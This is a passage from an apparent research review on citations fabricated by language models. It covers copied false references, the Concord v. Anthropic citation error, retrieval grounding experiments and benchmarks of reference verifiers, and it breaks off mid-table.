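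| Year, volume and pages | 2021, 20(3), 279–296 | 2022, 27, 3515–3531 | Neither location contains such a paper |

The false title could have come from combining the main words of several real works. Williamson's *Digital Education Governance* (2016) introduced research on the software behind education data. Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva also wrote about policy-making and governance for a special issue on the datafication of education.

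The Google Scholar entry that Tay discussed in 2025 had 43 citations, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A 2019 paper could not have cited an article from 2021 or 2022, so Google Scholar may have the wrong dates or may have combined different references under one title. The early dates are therefore weak evidence that the reference is older than chatbots.

A study of this reference, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (Spennemann, 2026), appeared in April 2026. It draws on 137 papers found through Google and Google Scholar. The false references in these papers combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in recurring patterns, and nearly 30% of cases were duplicates.

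If authors had mainly copied the reference from one another, we would expect more exact duplicates. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's example, 151 of the 196 misprints (77%) repeated an earlier one. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that chatbots separately assembled many versions of the Williamson reference. Some authors may also have copied the title and then changed the journal or year.

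Spennemann then asked ChatGPT 5-mini about Williamson with web search off, and the answer treated the false paper as genuine. With search on, ChatGPT identified the paper as non-existent. Its explanation of how it produces references is weaker evidence, because a model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text and can't inspect its own workings.

Spennemann examined ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. Most of the references were genuine or partly accurate, but 9.2% were fabricated, and one reference exactly matched the most common version of the false Williamson reference. So a chatbot can supply this reference to someone who has never seen it in a paper. The match does not show whether the model independently assembled the reference, learned it in training or found it online.

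Xu and colleagues tested whether models repeat invented references by giving them the same requests several times. The best average stability score was 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invented ones. Some invented references therefore do recur, so two people who ask the same model similar questions could receive the same false reference. Famous papers such as "U-Net" came up most often, in line with Niimi's results for much-cited papers. Neither study systematically compared the references that different models invent.

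Repeated fabrications are weaker evidence of copying than repeated misprints. People who use the same chatbot may get the same fabricated reference independently, whereas two typists rarely make the same error by chance.

### The NeuralRGB-D reference

Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an earlier paper. The reference credits Z. Zhu and five others with "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. CVPR published no such paper that year. The same reference appears in the first version of a preprint by Beltran and colleagues about mapping with an endoscope, though later versions correct it.

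Ansari thinks a language model probably learned the false reference from the preprint during training and then reproduced it for the NeurIPS authors. He calls this "contamination inheritance". Zhao and colleagues also warn of such a loop, because developers often train models on the open-access papers that now contain fabricated references.

The NeuralRGB-D case does not prove this happened. Ansari did not examine any model's training data or establish which model, if any, the NeurIPS authors had used. The dates also leave little time for it. Ansari describes the preprint as a 2022 version, but its arXiv number, 2412.13176, dates from December 2024. A developer would have had to train a model on the preprint and release that model in time for the authors to use it in a paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. That is possible, but a model would be unlikely to memorise a reference from one preprint.

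There are simpler explanations. The NeurIPS authors could have copied the reference from the preprint themselves, or a chatbot with web search could have found it there. Both papers could also have taken it from a third source, or from chatbots that generated the same text. A better test would turn off web search and compare a model trained before December 2024 with a later version. If only the later one produced the reference, training would be a more convincing explanation.

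### What authors and reviewers check

This copying depends on authors and reviewers not looking up references. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers through social media and by emailing 300 randomly chosen authors and programme committee members from the eight conferences. Of the 97 people who responded, they excluded three who said both that they often copied entries without checking and that they checked every field.

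Of the remaining 94 respondents, 39 (41.5%) said they copied and pasted BibTeX entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17.3%) had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, although 31 said they often or very often came across invented references.

Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers. Of these, 23 (76.7%) did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a false reference in a submission. The sample is so small that sampling error alone could put the first percentage anywhere from about 59% to 88%. When respondents found a suspicious reference, 44.4% ignored it or checked it privately, so the authors and editors would not have heard about it.

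The survey may make researchers seem more careful than they are, because people tend to overstate their diligence and those who volunteered may care more about the subject than most researchers do. Xu and colleagues write that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations more often, but the survey can't establish that, since nobody watched the participants write or checked their papers.

### Copied fabrications that count as real

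Copying can also cause fabricated references to be undercounted. Zhao and colleagues treat a title as genuine if several papers cite it consistently. This rule protects obscure, genuine reports, but it also accepts invented titles that have been copied. They would probably accept "Education governance and datafication" and every reference to it in the four archives they examined.

The result can also depend on when the search takes place. Suppose one paper cites an invented title that appears nowhere else in Google Scholar. An audit would include that reference in its estimate. If five more authors copy the title over the next year, a repeat audit could accept all six references, and the estimate for the original paper would fall even though nobody had corrected it.

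The number of citation-only records is growing, which suggests that this undercount is growing too. Its size is unknown because some of those records are for real works that nobody can find online.

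## Giving the model real sources to cite

With retrieval grounding, a model does not have to produce sources from memory, but it can still make errors when it chooses among the retrieved documents, describes them and writes the references.

### From question to reference

A chatbot that cites from a search goes through five steps.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the request into search terms | It skips the search, or looks for a work that it has misremembered |
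| Search | A search engine or database returns pages or records | The right work is missing, or the results include a false entry |
| Selection | The model chooses which results to use | It picks a similar but different work |
| Claim | The model writes a sentence based on the source | The sentence goes beyond what the source supports |
| Reference | The model or a program writes the entry | The model changes the authors, title or identifier |

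A model can cite a wholly invented source if it never searches, or if it searches, finds nothing and answers anyway. The search can also return an invented source, such as the Google Scholar entry for "Education governance and datafication", which the model may then copy. The model can credit a real author with a non-existent work if it finds the person but keeps a title it has misremembered. Even after finding the right work, it can give the wrong authors or another work's identifier when it writes the citation.

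### One article, retyped or copied

In 2025 a lawyer at Latham & Watkins gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude a link to a journal article, which a colleague had found with a Google search, and asked for a formatted legal citation. The firm was defending Anthropic in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics in Claude's training data. The citation went into a footnote in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (Chen, 2025), a sworn statement by an Anthropic data scientist.

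| Field | Citation in the footnote | Article at the link |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Title | A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data | Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events (and a subtitle) |
| Journal and year | *American Statistician*, 2024 | The same |
| Volume and pages | 78, 437–449 | The same |

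The lawyer, Ivana Dukanovic, told the court that Claude had returned the correct journal, year and link but with a false title and false authors (*Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, 2025). The firm's staff corrected the volume and page numbers. They opened the link and reviewed the article, but did not notice that its title and authors differed from those in the citation.

Dukanovic does not say whether Claude opened the link. The link's DOI contains the journal's serial number and the year 2024, but not the title, authors, volume or pages. Claude therefore got right what it could have worked out from the link alone, which suggests that it never read the page.

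Claude also made two smaller errors in the same statement. It changed the title of a university web page, and it added "Lower" to the name of the company Windward Environmental. That word may have come from the title of the company's report, which begins "Lower Duwamish Waterway".

A program that copies stored records would take the DOI from the link, look it up in Crossref and insert the details the publisher deposited. The model could still choose the article, but it would not write the authors' names or the title, so it could not replace McGrath and Burke with other people.

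In *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She considered the problem less serious than it first appeared, because a person had found a real article and the link was correct. But she struck out the paragraph that relied on the citation and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole statement. Fortune (2025) reported the false citation, and Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) covered the ruling.

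### Measuring the difference

In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) compared retyping with copying. He took 104 papers from DBLP, a free computer science bibliography, and described them loosely, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find each paper and produce its BibTeX entry.

In one version of the test, Claude had only web search. In another, it searched DBLP and typed the entry itself. In the last, it searched DBLP and passed the chosen record's key to a program, which fetched the entry and saved it to a file without showing it to Claude. The table gives averages over three runs.

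| Result | Web search | DBLP, retyped | DBLP, copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details, such as a DOI or pages | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Incomplete author list | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

When Claude retyped entries from DBLP, it left out many details but introduced no false ones. It introduced false details only when it used web search, where it changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers it could not find. In this test, searching a bibliographic database was enough to prevent false details, and copying the record instead of retyping it also prevented omissions.

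Copying scored well partly because Szeider took the correct answers from DBLP too, so any entry copied from the right record had to match. The 82.7% therefore measures how often Claude picked the right paper. It picked a wrong one about as often with every method, partly because some descriptions fitted several papers. This mistake can be harder to notice in a copied record, because every field is accurate for the wrong paper.

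OpenScholar, a research system that Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2024, also ties citations to stored records. It searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages, which the model cites by number. In its developers' tests, GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

### Search-enabled models and 931 papers

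*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (April 2026) reports a larger test of models that could search the web. The researchers chose 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, some were rarely cited papers from 2015 to 2025, and the rest were papers from 2025 or 2026, most of them too recent for the models to have learned in training.

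They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each paper, plus the second author if there were only two, and asked for a BibTeX entry. They accepted the details of any citable version, such as a preprint. The table shows the percentage of correct fields for all three models combined.

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
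| First author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Venue | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| All fields, including entry type | 83.6 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 |

Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Most faults were omissions, with 10.1% of fields missing. Another 3.5% of fields were partly correct, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from another work or the wrong version. Many of the title errors were small differences in wording or formatting.

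The high score for authors is misleading, because the researchers checked only the first author's surname, which they had already given to the model. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, with 310 fewer entries counted as correct. Most of those 310 had a shortened author list or a name formatted differently, but about 124 (40%) had extra names or mostly wrong ones. So about 4% of all the entries combined the right first author with people who apparently did not write the paper.

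The models did worse on recent papers even though they searched for more than 97% of them. The researchers think models often find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory. But they acknowledge that the companies' interfaces do not show whether a model copied a detail from a search result or reconstructed it. Some search results may also have lacked page numbers.

Consulting more sources did not guarantee better entries. For recent papers, GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per paper and got 56.9% of fields right, while Gemini consulted eight and got 83.4% right.

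### Fetching the authoritative record

The researchers also tested a program that fetches a paper's record from Crossref or from a server run by Zotero, the maker of a reference manager. In one arrangement, the model could call this program while searching the web. In the other, the model wrote an entry first, then revised it to match the record the program fetched. The table shows the percentage of correct fields.

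| Model | Web search only | Model calls the program | Model revises its entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | Not tested | 94.9 |

Revision raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model called the program itself.

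The researchers attribute the better result to separating the search from the revision, but some of the advantage may come from starting with the right identifier. According to the published procedure, the program in the revision test looked up the link, DOI or title stored with the test paper, while the model in the other arrangement first had to find the identifier. A user with a vague description would not have that identifier.

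The researchers used Zotero's server to compile the correct answers too, which could also have biased the results. They found a gain of 9.8 percentage points across the three subjects where they had also consulted DBLP or PubMed, compared with 2.8 in materials science, where they had not. If the shared source had inflated the results, we would expect the larger gain in materials science.

Fetching a record helps less if the model has chosen the wrong paper. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper on relapse after surgery for upper urinary tract cancer, it returned the title, journal and DOI of a different article from the same year by the same first author, Yamashita. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries were complete substitutions like this. In this case the request included the title, so comparing it with the title in the answer would have revealed the mistake.

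### Invented links from research agents

Companies also sell "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report with links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* compares two of these with eight models that do a simpler search, using about 23,000 links from their answers to research questions. When a link failed, the researchers checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for a saved copy. They classed failed links with a saved copy as dead and the rest as invented.

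| System | Links per question | Links that failed | Links classed as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with simpler search | 3.0–24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

At these rates, an average Gemini report would contain about 15 invented links and an OpenAI report one or two. The researchers conclude that agents invent links more often than simpler search models, but this result comes entirely from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models.

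The archive is incomplete, so some links classed as invented may once have worked, and the researchers seem too confident in calling their rates a lower bound. Comparing the systems is more informative. None of the failed links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy, while more than half of those from two Claude models did. This suggests that the OpenAI models wrote some links without taking them from search results.

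In a separate test covering 32 academic subjects, the failure rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. When the researchers gave three of them a link checker to use while answering, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. But a working link can still lead to the wrong source, as happens when a citation includes an identifier that belongs to another paper.

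### Did the models in GhostCite search?

Xu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the evidence that retrieval helps. When they switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average share of invalid references rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. The rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0% for GPT-5 and fell from 75.8% to 68.1% for Baidu's ERNIE.

For nine of the 13 models, however, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. The change would probably have been larger if these models had searched and cited what they found, which fits the researchers' caveat about their settings. The prompt also discouraged searching by asking for references "based on your knowledge", and it required an exact number, which left no room for a model to give fewer when it ran out of real papers.

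The result is therefore weak evidence against retrieval, but it does show that turning on search is not enough. An evaluation needs to record whether the model searched, as the BibTeX researchers did, and whether each cited work appeared in the search results.

### What retrieval prevents

Retrieval protects best against wholly invented sources, provided that the system can cite only records it has retrieved and can report that it found nothing. A chatbot that can write any link or title lacks this protection, even with search turned on. Neither kind of system would detect a false record in the database.

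The same restriction prevents most citations that credit real authors with non-existent works, because the title has to come from a record. If the model retypes the reference, it can still alter the title, as Claude did in the *Concord* case.

A successful search is not enough to prevent citations that pair a real title with the wrong authors, because the model can find the right paper and still add or replace names. Copying the whole record prevents this unless the record itself is wrong. It also keeps the DOI with the work it belongs to. But if the model supplies another paper's DOI, the program will fetch that paper's record, so the system should check that the fetched title and authors match the work the user wanted.

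### Real sources that do not support the claim

A search engine looks for pages on the same subject as the query, but even a close match may not support the sentence that cites it. The model may also read only an excerpt, leave out a condition or state a cautious finding too strongly.

Legal research tools have hallucinated even when they could search large collections of real legal documents. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 with just over 200 questions, and the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The researchers counted false statements of law and real sources cited for things they did not support, so the figures don't measure how often the tools invented cases. They are also too old to describe current products. But the same kind of fault appeared in 2026 in *Leiske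 v. Kidd*, where a brief cited real cases with false quotations and descriptions.

General search tools have had similar trouble. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that the citations of AI search engines fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Du and colleagues tested research agents in 2025 and found citation accuracy ranging from 78% to 94%. In a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The three studies used different measures, so their figures do not form a trend.

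The parties in *Concord* also disputed whether the article supported Chen's claim. Chen had cited it to show that statisticians widely accept a 25% relative margin of error for extremely rare events. Dukanovic said that McGrath and Burke recommend a margin between 10% and 50%, which she said supported Chen's figure. The plaintiffs argued in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that such a broad range does not make 25% a settled standard.

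The article supports a 25% margin as a reasonable choice, but one recommendation cannot show that statisticians widely accept it. The court chose a margin of about 11.3%. Copying the publisher's record would have corrected the title and authors, but it would not have settled the disagreement over the margin.

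## Checking references against databases

Retrieval helps while a model is writing, but editors, reviewers and judges usually receive a finished text. They need a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a reference matches a real record. Two figures describe how well it works. The detection rate is the share of fabricated references it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct references it flags.

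### Matching titles

Xu and colleagues built a verifier called CiteVerifier for their audit of conference papers. It handles a reference in up to five steps and stops as soon as it finds a match:

1. GROBID, a program that reads reference lists in PDF files, splits the entry into authors, title, venue and year.
2. CiteVerifier looks for the title among the results of its earlier searches.
3. It searches a local copy of DBLP and then Google Scholar.
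4. It searches the web.
5. A language model reads the original entry again, in case GROBID split it wrongly, and the searches start over.

To decide what counts as a match, CiteVerifier compares titles by edit distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. The usual formula converts the distance *d* into a similarity between 0 and 1:

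similarity = 1 − d / length of the longer title

CiteVerifier accepts a reference if the best candidate scores above 0.9. In a 50-character title, that allows up to four wrong characters. The table applies the formula to five references, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The first comes from a NeurIPS 2025 paper that CiteVerifier flagged, and the others are examples from earlier sections.

| Reference | Fault | Compared with | Similarity | Result |
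|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson | Wholly invented source | Best search result | Below 0.90 | Flagged |
| "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and others | Real author, non-existent work | "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives" | 0.63 | Flagged |
| "Functional human beige adipocytes from induced pluripotent stem cells", by Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur | Real title, wrong authors | The same title | 1.00 | Accepted |
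| "Attention Is All You Want" | Near-miss title | "Attention Is All You Need" | 0.84 | Flagged |
| "Deep leaning", by Samuel LeCun Jackson | Misspelt title, wrong author | "Deep learning" | 0.92 | Accepted |

The adipocyte reference gets a perfect score although none of the three people it names wrote the paper, because CiteVerifier reads the authors, venue and year but does not use them in its decision. The number of changed characters it allows depends on the length of the title. Replacing "need" with "want" changes four characters, which is too many for a short title but would pass in any title of more than 40 characters.

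Title matching can also flag a work that exists. One IJCAI paper cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane. The authors and conference are right, but the cited work's real title is much longer and worded differently, so the search failed and a person had to find the work.

Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 as the cutoff because it separates references in real papers from model-written ones fairly well. Only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of model-written ones. When they checked 400 of the model-written references that CiteVerifier had rejected, 98% were invalid. In published papers, however, only 29% of the 2,530 references it flagged were invalid.

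The drop happened mostly because false references are much rarer in published papers. About half the model-written references were false, compared with only 739 of the 2.2 million published ones, or about one in 3,000. CiteVerifier wrongly flagged only 0.08% of the genuine published references, but those 1,791 mistakes still outnumbered the correct flags by more than two to one.

The researchers also checked 400 published references that CiteVerifier had accepted and found no faults. That result is still compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean CiteVerifier had missed some 16,000 faulty references.

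### Adding authors and identifiers

A verifier can catch the adipocyte reference by comparing authors as well as titles. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, present a web tool on the AtomGPT platform that does this. A language model splits the reference into fields, and the tool searches Semantic Scholar for similar papers and scores each one out of 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

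The author figure is the percentage of the listed surnames that appear on the real paper. The tool keeps the highest score and labels the reference "verified" at 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

The adipocyte reference has the right title and journal but no correct authors, so it scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75 and counts as partial, which is enough to make a careful reader look again. But one correct surname out of five would raise the score to 80, and the tool would mark the reference as verified. If the language model fails to extract any authors, the tool uses the title score in place of the author score, and the reference gets 100.

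On GPTZero's 100 hallucinated NeurIPS references, the tool labelled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. Its detection rate was 94% if partial counts as a detection. Most detections depended on the author comparison. Of the 47 references in the lowest band that had extracted authors, 45 had an author score below 30. The 28 partial references had an average title score of 93.6, so a tool that checked only titles would have accepted many of them.

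The test included no genuine references, so it can't show how often the tool flags real ones as fabricated. Some of the tool's detections may also be accidental. When Semantic Scholar is busy and returns nothing, the tool gives the reference a score of zero, which looks the same as a fabrication.

A verifier can also look up a reference's identifier, such as its DOI. A fabricated reference may carry a working identifier borrowed from another paper, so the verifier has to compare the record it opens with the reference. This comparison is quick and precise, but fewer than half of the genuine references in HALLMARK, the test collection by Kim and colleagues, have a DOI.

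### Comparing verifiers on HALLMARK

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, 1,036 genuine and 1,490 faulty. The main results come from a set of 1,119 references, 513 genuine and 606 faulty.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.6% | 16.1% |
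| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as an optional tool | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| Two-stage cascade of bibtex-updater and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The models working alone judged each reference from memory, without search. The program bibtex-updater uses no language model. It searches Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar, picks the record with the closest title and authors, and compares the fields one by one. If it finds too little evidence either way, it gives no verdict.

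With the tool, Sonnet caught nearly every faulty reference but also raised far more false alarms. The row for Sonnet alone is from September 2026, and the row for Sonnet with the tool is from May. In May, Sonnet alone had a false positive rate of 12.7%, so adding the tool more than tripled it.

Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to how models use search results. A model tends to flag a reference as soon as one database has no match, but every database lacks many real papers. To test this, the researchers searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied three fixed rules to the same results.

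| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule nearly eliminates false alarms, but it detects only a quarter of the faulty references because many of them have real titles. A good verifier should therefore flag a reference either when no database has the work or when a database lists it with different details. It also has to distinguish an empty result from a failed search. Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' requests during this experiment, and OpenAlex began requiring an access key in early 2026. A program that treats such a rejection as "not found" will flag an author's reference as fabricated because of a technical fault.

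In the cascade, bibtex-updater checks every reference first and passes those it can't settle to Sonnet, which can run further searches. Bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed on the other 237. Sonnet judged 151 of these faulty and 2 genuine, and left 84 undecided, which the cascade counted as faulty.

These counts suggest that Sonnet contributed very little here. If the cascade had flagged all 237 references, only two verdicts would have changed. The low false positive rate comes almost entirely from bibtex-updater, which had confirmed nearly all the genuine references before Sonnet checked any.

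Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater and HALLMARK together, which weakens the headline result. For this reason, they call the tool's results an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. Nearly all the genuine references also come from DBLP, one of the databases the tool searches. On a second public set of 831 references, the cascade had the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 5.8%.

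The tool did much worse on biomedical references. It gave no verdict on 71% of the 152 genuine ones from 2021 to 2023. Sonnet helped here, because the cascade reached a verdict on every genuine reference and still detected 97.5% of the faulty ones. But the cascade's false positive rate was 18.9%, five times its rate for machine-learning papers.

### Which kinds of fabrication verifiers catch

Detection rates differ widely between kinds of error, which the overall rates don't show. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 alone, bibtex-updater alone, and GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater's findings in its prompt.

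| Kind | GPT-5.1 alone | bibtex-updater alone | GPT-5.1 with the tool's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented source | 93.4% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Real author, non-existent work | 89.4% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Real title, wrong authors | 44.8% | 98.5% | 47.8% |
| Borrowed identifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Near-miss title | 57.7% | 88.5% | 50.0% |
| Real work, wrong venue | 85.1% | 44.7% | 68.1% |

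GPT-5.1 missed more than half of the references with wrong authors, even when the prompt included the mismatch that bibtex-updater had found. Kim and colleagues think the model dismissed many of these mismatches as database errors. A verifier that finds a contradiction should therefore report it directly instead of leaving a language model to decide whether it matters.

The tool's 98.5% for wrong authors is probably too optimistic, because HALLMARK's makers created most of these references by replacing a paper's whole author list with another's. Kim and colleagues also tested verifiers on 341 journal references that ChatGPT had written for Walters and Wilder's 2023 study. In that test, bibtex-updater caught all 139 wholly invented sources but only 3 of the 12 real titles with wrong authors. It found the real work by its title but did not flag the false names.

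On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96.1% of the invented sources and 18.2% of the wrong author lists. Qwen3-235B caught 11 of the 12 wrong author lists, but it also flagged 86% of the genuine references. Among the more selective verifiers, GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as an optional tool caught the most wrong author lists, but only 4 of the 12. Twelve references are too few for a precise rate, but the result agrees with the title-matching example above. Checks often end too early because a search has found the right title.

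GPT-5.1 with the tool had a false positive rate of 4.5% on the ChatGPT references, compared with 47.0% on HALLMARK's main set. The genuine references in the ChatGPT collection are all journal articles, which databases cover well, so the tool rarely gave GPT-5.1 an ambiguous result. A verifier's false positive rate therefore depends on which references it is tested on.

### How many flags are right

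More than half of the references in HALLMARK's main set are faulty. In real papers, nearly all references are genuine, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is:

precision = D × p / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

Here *D* is the detection rate, *F* the false positive rate and *p* the share of references that are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated *p* at 0.39% for arXiv in August 2025. At that rate, 100,000 references would include 390 fabrications. The cascade would catch 386 of them and wrongly flag 3,686 genuine references, so about one flag in ten would be correct.

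| Verifier | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 85 | 4,283 | 1.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 357 | 16,037 | 2.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with optional tool | 386 | 42,932 | 0.9% |
| Cascade | 386 | 3,686 | 9.5% |

The cascade's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%, roughly a tenth of its actual rate, for half of its flags to be correct. Detecting more fabricated citations would hardly help, because the cascade already catches nearly all of them.

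The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fabrications are. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic rate, at which about 35% of the cascade's flags would be correct. The 2% rate is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for SSRN but five times their estimate for arXiv. In real submissions, Kim and colleagues measured a rate indistinguishable from zero.

Real reference lists are also messier than HALLMARK's. They contain ordinary mistakes in volume numbers and years, as well as abbreviated journal names, which caused many of bibtex-updater's false alarms. Flagging the mistakes can help an author correct the list, but someone looking for fabrications still has to sort through those flags.

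### Five tools on complete documents

Badalova and Mayr of the German research institute GESIS tested five free verifiers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 genuine and 33 faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
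| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

If these rates held at arXiv's level of fabrication, fewer than one in a hundred of each tool's flags would be correct. HalRef flagged genuine references about as often as faulty ones, though it is designed for papers in the ACL conference format, which may have put it at a disadvantage. HalluCiteChecker searches only DBLP, arXiv and the ACL's archive, so it can't confirm many references outside computing.

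This test is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references come from one document. Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong venues and DOIs as faults, so the detection rates cover more than fabrications. But the false alarms point to a risk in checking whole documents. HALLMARK gives each verifier a clean BibTeX entry, while most of these tools can start from a PDF, and Badalova and Mayr list errors in reading PDFs among the main practical problems. İlter's first audit failed in the same way.

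Some tools can't finish a large job. Kim and colleagues tried to run another verifier, HaRC, on HALLMARK, but Google Scholar blocked its searches, so HaRC checked none of the 1,119 references.

### Language models as judges

Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models in their study to judge 100 references from their audit, half valid and half invalid. The average accuracy was 38%, worse than random guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%. It caught all 50 invalid references, but it also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

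HALLMARK's newer models did much better. On an evenly split set, the rates in the table above would give an accuracy of about 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.1. Progress between model generations may not explain all of this improvement, because Llama 4 Maverick, which appears in both studies, scored 35% with Xu and colleagues, while its HALLMARK rates would give about 73%.

The two tests must therefore differ in other important ways. Xu and colleagues took their invalid references from papers that had passed peer review, while most of HALLMARK's are altered copies of real ones. The prompts also differed, and Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt alone could change a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. An average well below 50% also suggests a systematic problem, because a model that guessed at random would get about half the answers right.

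Hosted models can change while keeping the same name. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of HALLMARK's genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. A conference that tests a model in spring can't assume the model will behave the same way at the autumn deadline.

Models that judge references from memory are less accurate on recent work. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after its training data ended. When Kim and colleagues gave 11 models genuine biomedical references from 2026, every model wrongly flagged at least 94% of them. In 89% of these false alarms, the model's stated reason was that the date was in the future or beyond its training data. New models will have these papers in their training data, but they will have the same problem with the next year's papers. A database search has no training cut-off,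 although databases take time to add new papers.

### Checking legal citations

Liu and colleagues tested verifiers on LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 legal excerpts. Of these, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are model-written summaries of what courts decided. The results below cover 390 excerpts set aside for testing. Recall is the detection rate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

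| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
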